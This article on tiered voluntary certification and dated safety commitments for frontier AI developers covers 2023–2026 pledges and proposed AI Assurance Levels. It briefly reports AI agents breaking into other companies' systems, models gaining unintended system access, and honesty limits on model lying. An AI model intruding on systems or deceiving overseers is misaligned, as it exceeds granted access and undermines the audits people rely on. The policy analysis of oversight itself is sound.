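# Tiered voluntary certification and adoption targets for AI safety practices

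## How a tiered voluntary scheme works

In a tiered voluntary scheme, firms choose to meet a published standard with more than one level and get public recognition for the level they reach. No law requires them to join, though a large customer may insist on it. Such schemes are common in environmental management, building and computer security. Since 2023, companies, standards bodies and researchers have started or proposed several for artificial intelligence (AI). These cover practices such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, protecting it from theft, and letting outsiders check its developer's claims.

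The firms fall into two groups. Perhaps half a dozen are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Tens of thousands or more are small builders, which make products using other companies' models. These products include AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user.

### The parts of a scheme

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. It defines a scheme as a set of rules that specify what is assessed, what requirements it must meet and how it is checked. The scheme owner develops and maintains those rules, and may be a government, a trade association or a certification company. When an AI developer writes its own safety policy, the developer is the scheme owner.

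Ownership of a scheme matters because the owner can change the rules. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, describes two risks. An owner may quietly dilute a standard once it has a good reputation, or tighten it after members have spent money on complying. Voting rules are one defence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) changes a standard only with the approval of two-thirds of the members who took part in drafting it and three-quarters of all voting members.

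A standard can specify either a result or a method. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and supplies a test, while a design standard specifies the metal and the diameter. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards because they leave room for invention, but such standards need good tests, and the tests for many AI risks are still poor. A standard can also cover too little. Carnahan and Phelps mention a coffee pot whose cord is certified but whose heating element has not been examined. Similarly, an audit of an AI company might cover its best-known model but leave out a riskier one used internally.

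The next step is to check whether the firm meets the standard. A firm's own statement that it does is a self-declaration, even if the firm hires a consultant and controls the work. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a firm, product or process meets the standard. The examination behind it is a third-party audit if the examiner is independent of both the firm and its customers. Carnahan and Phelps associate self-declaration with cases where a breach would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products afterwards. Recalls work poorly for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are free to download, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

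An audit describes a system at the time of the audit, so schemes repeat the check at intervals, a practice ISO/IEC call surveillance. For AI, the intervals may have to be very short. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of frontier developers, argues that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model, its filters or the tools it can use. It recommends continuous automated testing alongside the periodic audit, and findings that lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding.

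Auditors and certification bodies also need to be checked, and this is done through accreditation, the formal recognition that they are competent and impartial. The chain of checks ends with the accreditation bodies, which attest to their own compliance with the standard that governs them, as Carnahan and Phelps note, although they may also review one another. Frontier AI has no settled accreditation system, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that the field set one up.

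A firm that passes gets a mark to display, an entry in a public register, or both. The register is more useful to a careful buyer because it can show what the certificate covers and whether it is still valid. A scheme may also set an adoption target, which is a practice, level or share of firms to be reached by a given date.

The last element of a scheme is the penalty for failure, which is often light. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee, so a firm that fails to comply may lose only the mark and the business it brought. A company that signed a pledge without a mark risks only its reputation.

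### What the tiers measure

A tier is one level in a graded scheme, but "level 3" means quite different things depending on what the owner chose to grade.

Each tier requires more safeguards than the one below it. LEED, the American rating system for green buildings, works this way, with Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum grades. Potoski and Prakash see the appeal of tiers in letting different firms choose the balance of cost and benefit that suits them. For AI, *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) cites IEEE 7001, an engineering standard with measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, in which makers reach higher levels by disclosing and explaining more.

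In a scheme with tiers of assurance, higher tiers require much the same safeguards but check them more thoroughly. Britain's Cyber Essentials, a basic computer-security certificate, has one level that uses a questionnaire and another that adds hands-on testing of the same controls. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose range from a few weeks of auditing with limited access up to continuous verification meant to catch deliberate deception. These levels indicate how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very bad.

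With capability-triggered tiers, a model's capabilities determine its tier, so the firm does not choose it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI applied this rule in August 2026. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached Critical for cyber attacks, so it introduced stricter security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Unlike LEED Platinum, which recognises good behaviour, a higher tier of this kind means there is more danger to manage.

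### Targets and uptake

Adoption targets differ in who has to act. When a target gives one firm a date to reach a level, that firm is responsible, and anyone can check afterwards whether it succeeded. A target for a share of the market, such as half of all builders certified by 2030, makes no single firm responsible. If the market falls short, each builder can blame the others, and the sponsor has to find some way to get more of them certified. The third type of target sets a date when the voluntary level becomes law. Firms then have a reason to reach the level early, since they will have to pay for the change anyway, but only as long as they believe the government will keep to its timetable. England's Code for Sustainable Homes, a graded rating for new houses, had a timetable of this type.

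The usual measure of progress is the uptake rate, which is the number of firms holding a valid certificate or commitment divided by the number that could hold one. The rate is easy to misread because it counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Suppose 900 of 100,000 small builders hold a certificate, for an uptake rate of 0.9%. If those builders are bigger than average, they could still make 15% of all sales in their market. Suppose also that five of six large developers have signed a pledge, for an uptake rate of 83%. The developer that stayed out could still make 30% of all sales in its market.

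| Invented scheme | Holders | Eligible firms | Uptake by firm | Uptake by market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for small builders | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 15% |
| Pledge for frontier developers | 5 | 6 | 83% | 70% |

The pledge's adoption rate is more than ninety times the certificate's when counted by firm, but less than five times when weighted by sales. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a sponsor can quote whichever makes its scheme look better. The pledge's rate by firm can also change sharply because it is calculated over so few firms. One more signature would raise it by 17 percentage points, while it would take nearly 17,000 new certificate holders to raise the certificate's rate as much.

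The numerator can also mislead. If some builders hold two certificates, 900 certificates may represent only 700 firms, and a count that includes expired certificates can never fall. The total also doesn't distinguish between tiers, so all 900 could be at the lowest one. Weighting by sales gives no weight to a model that a developer uses only internally, yet Brundage and colleagues stress that harm can arise from systems no customer ever uses.

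### Why a firm would join

Meeting a standard costs money, so firms need a reason to do it. Potoski and Prakash start from the problem that some firms would behave better if customers, investors or regulators rewarded them for it, and some of those people would gladly do so, but they cannot tell which firms behave well. A firm's own claims give them little help. Potoski and Prakash therefore treat a voluntary programme as a club. In economics, a club good is excludable, meaning outsiders can be kept from using it, and non-rival, meaning one member's use doesn't leave less for the others. A toll road with no traffic is a standard example. In a voluntary programme, the club good is the label's reputation, and members pay for it mostly through the cost of meeting the standard, with fees a smaller part.

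Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, turned this idea into a formal model. A firm can make its product the ordinary way at cost *d*, or with an extra degree of care *θ* at cost *d + αθ*. Each buyer gets a private benefit *f(θ)* from a careful product but cannot observe *θ*. Without a club, no firm can charge extra for care, and every firm picks *θ* = 0. A club that sets *θ* and enforces it makes the claim believable, so members can charge a premium of up to *f(θ)*. Each member pays *αθ* for the care itself and a share *c(n)* of the club's running costs, where *n* is the number of members. Joining is worthwhile when

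*f(θ) − αθ − c(n) > 0*.

The cost share *c(n)* falls at first, because more members split the expense of writing the standard and advertising the logo, then rises as the club becomes crowded and harder to monitor. If anyone may join, firms will keep joining until crowding has used up the gain from membership, making the club larger than its existing members would like. Care also benefits people who never buy the product, and this public benefit grows with the total amount of care, *nθ*. Where the public benefit is large enough, a government sponsor may want to encourage entry that an industry sponsor would restrict. This plausibly applies to AI safety, since a cyber attack carried out with a stolen model can harm people who are not customers of any AI company.

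Firms have motives besides signalling to buyers. Those in the same industry share a reputation, so an accident at one company can damage them all. Potoski and Prakash find that large firms, which have the most to lose from this, tend to lead in founding industry programmes. Firms also hope to forestall regulation by persuading legislators that the problem is already being dealt with. The Cato Institute's 2003 article *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* argued that corporate environmentalism is profitable mainly because it influences regulation, with cost savings and green marketing playing modest parts. Potoski and Prakash grant that this is plausible for many industry programmes, but it cannot explain why campaign groups critical of business set up their own programmes.

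The kind of scheme a firm wants depends on its main motive for joining. A firm that wants to stand out to buyers needs a strict label that rivals cannot easily get. One that fears for the industry's reputation wants every competitor to join, and one that mainly wants to avoid a law may accept any scheme that satisfies legislators. Other firms join because their customers require it. American car makers, for example, require many of their suppliers to hold ISO 14001, the international certificate for environmental management. Under a procurement requirement like this, a supplier cannot win a contract without the certificate, but holding it does not necessarily earn the supplier a higher price.

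### How schemes fail

Van 't Veld and Kotchen assume that all firms are identical, so their model can't predict which firms will join. In practice, many schemes go wrong through adverse selection, the tendency of a lax scheme to attract poor performers who want the label's reputation. These firms can get the label with little effort, and it makes them look like better performers. Once buyers notice, the label loses value and good firms have less reason to keep it.

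Raising the standard can limit a scheme's effect because credible programmes, as Potoski and Prakash observe, tend to fill up with firms that were already doing more than the law required. The certificate then helps buyers to sort firms but does little to change how they behave. Firms with weaker practices can be more valuable members if joining makes them improve. In *Government Clubs*, a study of programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, Coglianese and Nash treat this tension between attracting members and upholding standards as inherent in all clubs. The total effect is the number of members multiplied by the average change in each, so a strict scheme with ten members can easily achieve less than a moderately strict one with a thousand.

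Free riding is taking a scheme's benefits without doing the work it asks for. Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, describe it as a particular concern with voluntary agreements between industry and regulators. A company can stay out of the scheme and still benefit when its competitors' work improves the industry's reputation or helps avoid a new law. It can also join and use the label without doing the work. Buyers can free ride too. If one hospital pays extra for audited AI and the vendor improves the product for everyone, other hospitals benefit without paying extra.

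Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" against members who shirk: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. All of them cost money, and they work only on firms that could comply but choose not to. A small supplier may have joined because a customer told it to, but lack the staff or knowledge to comply. More inspections will reveal its failures, but training or simpler requirements would help it more.

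Whatever the cause, the result may be symbolic adoption, in which an organization holds the certificate or signs the pledge without changing its practice. An uptake rate cannot distinguish symbolic adopters from sincere ones because it counts both the same way.

There is some evidence that clubs can still change behaviour. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared about 3,700 American facilities under the Clean Air Act, some with ISO 14001 certification and some without. They estimated that certified facilities complied with the law better than they would have outside the programme, after allowing for their past records and for the likelihood that better-run plants sign up. Initial certification cost $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility. Potoski and Prakash suspected that mandatory outside audits explained the effect but had no direct evidence for it.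 Their later review discusses this result alongside failures such as Sustainable Slopes, an American ski industry programme with no discernible effect on environmental performance.

### The age of the AI schemes

No comparable study of an AI scheme exists, mainly because the schemes are so new. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023. Anthropic (2026) described its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, as a little over two years old when it issued the third version in February. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the changes substantial, so those two years did not test one fixed set of rules. Certification is even newer. In April 2024, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) described the system of AI standards, auditors and certificates as "almost ready but not running yet", held back partly by weak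 demand from buyers.

Older schemes in other industries have run long enough for researchers to see who joined, who left, what members did differently and what happened when a target date arrived. ISO 14001, for example, began in 1996 and had 250,000 participating facilities by 2010. These schemes are imperfect guides to AI, because a chemical plant's emissions are easier to measure than an AI model's risks and do not change in kind every few months. AI schemes may eventually produce similar evidence about small builders, because there are many of them. They probably never will for frontier developers, because researchers cannot repeat a comparison that needed 3,700 facilities with only six companies.

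## Dated safety commitments by frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers have made most of their safety promises in public pledges, usually at a government's invitation. The main ones are the 2023 commitments to the White House, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. None leads to a certificate. The 2023 pledge had no deadline, the Seoul pledge had one, and the companies behind the Accord have agreed to several.

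### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first four commitments concern safety and security. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses and dangerous abilities, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The other four concern public trust, and range from labelling AI-generated audio and images to using AI against problems such as climate change.

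The companies said they would start immediately and continue until regulations on the same issues came into force, but they set no completion dates. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so it did not cover a new model less powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version covered any new model more powerful than the company's own best.

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text, and gave every company a one or a zero on each. Two researchers made all 480 judgements separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, which ruled out leaks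 and press reports. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering a trust and safety team, which required a company to identify such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal testing institute access to their models.

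The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues also found that the July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%. This is nearly the same comparison, because the July group consisted of the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 37%. The scores therefore can't separate the effects of Forum membership, signing early, and being a large company with plenty of staff to write safety documents. The Forum may have helped, since it publishes technical reports meant partly to make such commitments easier to carry out. Membership itself also earned a point on the indicator for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, but that explains at most 3 percentage points of the 34-point gap. Wang and colleagues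 suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better.

The companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but half of them received the points by default because they made no such models. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have some reason to keep quiet here, because a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company met each security indicator, so some disclosure must be possible. Some signatories also had few weights to protect, because they largely did not develop models. Secrecy is harder to justify for the next-lowest score, 34% for rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, because a reward works only if people know about it.

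A score built on public evidence measures how well a company has documented its compliance. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could fulfil the other seven without publishing evidence and score zero on them. A company could also earn a point for describing a programme that works badly. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against those steps. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

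The scores also lack a baseline, because nobody measured the same 30 indicators before July 2023. OpenAI's 83% may therefore include many things it would have done without the pledge. The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out. Wang and colleagues call this a key design flaw, and suggest that signatories of future pledges publish a report after six months listing what they did for each commitment and what they changed. Wang and colleagues also want more precise wording, and different commitments for companies in different parts of the industry.

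### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, signatories agreed not to develop or deploy the model.

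Outsiders could easily check the pledge because it called for one public document by one date. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, all of them signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the coding start-up Magic and the South Korean internet company Naver had published theirs before the end of 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. The other three were Cohere, Nvidia and xAI, although xAI offered only a draft. xAI promised a revised version within three months, missed that date too, and published its final framework in August 2025.

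In March 2025, a month after the deadline, eight signatories had still published nothing: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Uptake was therefore 60%. It was higher among the developers of the most capable models, since every leading American developer had at least a draft.

The pledge does not account for all twelve frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its first days before the Seoul summit. The four that appeared in early February are better evidence that the deadline mattered, because those companies could have published at any time in the previous nine months. However, a company could meet the deadline without showing that it was following its framework or having an outside body approve the contents.

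The frameworks mostly use capability-triggered tiers, but they differ considerably in what they cover and how precisely they define thresholds. Meta's first version covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would uniquely enable a particular catastrophe, which left much to the company's judgement. xAI's final framework set numerical limits. Its model was to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The second limit is precise and easy to check, but a model that lies 45% of the time on the test would meet it.

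Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the list of risks the company tracks and allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Anthropic's third version, from February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Counting published frameworks does not capture these changes, because a company is still counted after weakening its framework.

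### Government testing before release

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test their most powerful models before release, in a voluntary review of up to 30 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the White House called off a planned signing in May over worries that the order would slow innovation. Two months before the order, Anthropic alarmed some officials by announcing that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

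OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House on 4 August to settle how the reviews would work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the resulting framework and that smaller developers objected. Their objection is reasonable, because they can't easily prepare for rules they haven't seen.

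On paper, this framework provides an outside examiner that the developer does not choose or pay, which the 2023 and Seoul pledges lacked. But the public can't tell what the companies agreed to, so it can't judge whether a company has complied or work out an uptake rate. It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them. That reason applies less to the basic rules about which models a company should submit, and when.

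### The White House Accord of September 2026

The next agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has a public text and private checks. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, the day he also told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. The signing followed disclosures that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

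The Accord describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber security, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
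3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports from both and sees that the company deals with the problems they identify.

A company is supposed to have all four layers at once, with no higher level to reach, so the layers are not tiers. National Law Review notes in its analysis of the agreement that they follow a pattern banks and public companies already use. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that the signatories had already taken or promised some of the steps in one form or another.

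The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed. Executives from the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing. Microsoft and Amazon had taken part in both earlier pledges, so the Accord includes fewer of the large American developers than the Seoul commitments did.

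| Company | Signed in 2023 | Score from Wang and colleagues | Seoul framework by March 2025 | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | 77% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73% | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | 67% | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Not scored | Draft | Yes |

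Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the main architect of the accord. He discussed the idea with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner and sent round a draft before the lunch. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped to gather support. This looks like the familiar case of an industry writing a voluntary standard to head off a law, although the signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in time.

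How much the signatories promised is open to dispute. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects that they only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Its author, who worked on binding agreements with companies at CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, says a government lawyer would strike out that wording because no one could prove a breach of it. The firmer "will" appears only in the promise to meet regularly and develop standards. This reading is a little too harsh, because in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies also call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Still, the September text had no dates, so a company that had done nothing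 could always say it was working on it.

Even the promise to meet carries some risk for the companies, because competitors who agree on standards can attract antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The law firm also notes that the Accord refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Few companies train such models, and none of the many others that deploy them has signed.

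### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December 2026, the six companies agreed to dates for safety commitments at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five steps from the White House statement, and CNA (2026) quotes several of them.

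| Deadline | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Firm |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Firm |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Firm |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Firm |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | An aim only |

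None of these dates had arrived by 6 December, so it was too early to say whether any company would meet them. The first three steps should be easy for companies of this size, since several already have internal safety teams and a company can hire an auditor by signing a contract.

The commitments set no deadline for the auditor to finish. If a company hires an auditor on 31 December and its board committee meets on 31 January, the auditor will have had a month. Even the least demanding of the AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues takes several weeks, so some committees may have to review compliance before they have an external report. They may also lack a settled standard for that review, since the company's own minimum standards are due on the same day. The White House statement calls these standards "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own, so the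 six companies could all meet the January deadline with different minimums.

Outsiders will also have trouble checking compliance. The roadmap is the only one of the five items that a company has to announce. A company could form its team, hire its auditor and adopt its standards without publishing anything about them, and researchers would then face the same difficulty that Wang and colleagues had with the 2023 commitments. The task force could check instead, since it now has a list of dates and regular contact with the companies, but the Accord does not assign any agency to supervise compliance.

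December 2026 also brought a separate statement, the Dumfries House Principles, which is not part of the Accord or its timetable.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The external audit is the part of the Accord that could add most to what developers already do, but it is also the least defined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the text does not specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, while another might agree to a scope so narrow that the auditor never looks at the most serious risks.

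Desai discloses in her article that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Her proposed remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would probably bring business to firms like hers. The gap she describes is still real. National Law Review finds that the Accord has no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or duty to publish results. It also raises the problem that the company being examined will choose and pay its examiner, an arrangement whose effects researchers have studied in other industries. California's new laws on checking AI auditors may eventually provide a definition that the Accord lacks.

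An auditor also needs enough access to find problems and enough independence to report them. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who finds a serious cyber-security flaw in a frontier model, after which the developer disputes the finding or presses for a narrower scope. If the evaluator gives way, the board committee may never learn how serious the flaw was, and the Accord does not specify what the committee should do if it does learn.

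Supporters reply that the companies have accepted a better arrangement than what came before and can improve it later. Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was a start and something the whole industry could agree on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called it "a start", but he has urged the industry to slow down and seems to have meant that much more was needed. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, was more satisfied. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes him as writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. At the Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, judged the framework "in many ways a positive step" but found that other questions remained open.

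A stronger argument for the vague wording is that AI changes so quickly that a detailed technical rule may soon be obsolete, and that companies know more about their systems than regulators do. National Law Review argues that a general duty to have effective controls and let outsiders test them could last longer. This is a good reason to leave the technical methods open, but a much weaker reason to leave out who may act as an auditor, because rules on conflicts of interest do not become obsolete when a new model appears.

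Other critics doubt that better drafting would be enough. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, told ABC News (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026) that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute at Harvard, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. The Accord does nothing about that race, so a signatory whose audit goes badly still has a commercial reason to release its model before a competitor does.

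### Whether a broken promise has legal consequences

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and it contains no penalties. The FTC could still act against a company that breaks it, because the agency enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It has long treated a broken public promise as a possible deception. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users by breaking its privacy promises.

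The same theory could apply to a safety pledge. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models and no auditor does, it has made a false statement that might affect what they buy. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies over possible deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December dates. He and Trump have both stressed that the government will strictly enforce existing law against bad conduct.

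In a case based on the Accord, the FTC might first have to show that a company had repeated the promise to its customers, because the White House published the December deadlines in its own statement. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to those customers. Vague wording makes any such case harder to prove. "Robust" controls could mean almost anything, and a company that only aimed to hold a board meeting has not clearly broken its word if the meeting never happens. The promise to hire an auditor by 31 December would be the easiest to test, because each company will either have one by then or not. This legal risk gives companies some reason to keep their firm promises, but also a reason to make fewer of them and to write "will aim to" more often.

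## Assurance levels and security levels proposed for frontier AI developers

The external audits promised in the Accord could range from a three-week test of one model to years of inspection inside the company, and the December deadline for hiring an auditor does not specify how extensive they must be. Eight months before the Accord, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this difference and how far a reader can rely on an auditor's findings. RAND, an American research organisation, had already published a separate five-level scale in 2024 for how well a company protects its model weights from theft. Neither is a certification scheme yet, because no body awards the levels.

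### The four AI Assurance Levels

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

An AAL-1 audit ("limited assurance") examines one system. The auditor sends questions to several versions of the model without seeing its internal workings, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The auditor also reads some internal documents and interviews key staff, but accepts most of what the company says without checking it. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion from a three-week audit: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This conclusion gives little information about the company's other models, and the audit could miss an ability that only a more skilled tester would draw out.

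At AAL-2 ("moderate assurance"), the auditor looks at one or more systems and at the company's broader safety practices. It gets partial access to the models' internals, samples of training logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and unredacted safety documents. It repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. The auditor still assumes that the areas it sampled resemble the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving it. A pass means that the company did what it said in the areas sampled, which is good evidence against carelessness but weak evidence against fraud.

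AAL-3 ("high assurance") covers everything the company does. Several accredited auditors have full access to the models, the training data and internal messages about safety, and they review major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the company has to pay them. The auditors assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one of them is honest and competent. If the company passes, a reader can be fairly sure that it has not hidden a large training run.

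At AAL-4 ("very high assurance"), assessors assume that the company may be trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do so. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. If the company passes, only small doubts remain, such as whether it used a method of evasion that nobody has thought of. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" because the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

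| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

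The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, where auditors start looking for deception as well as mistakes. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss such deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the car maker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only during emissions tests. An AI company could similarly give auditors a safer model than the one it uses internally.

### Recommended levels and dates

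Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a "near-term goal" for the most advanced developers. This group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time.

The recommendation sets no deadline for reaching either level, which makes it weaker than the Seoul commitments, which set one. The dates in the table are estimates of when each kind of audit would become possible, and the two for 2027 depend on large investments starting soon. A leading developer that had no AAL-2 audit by December 2026 had therefore missed only a goal.

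A few audits at the lowest level already exist. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first. Three of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, and others work at a product-testing company and an AI insurance company, both of which could gain business if audits became common. Not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

The main promoter of the levels is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-founded in 2025. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its aim is to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". AVERI launched on 15 January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised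 $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

### Who would ask for audits, and who would do them

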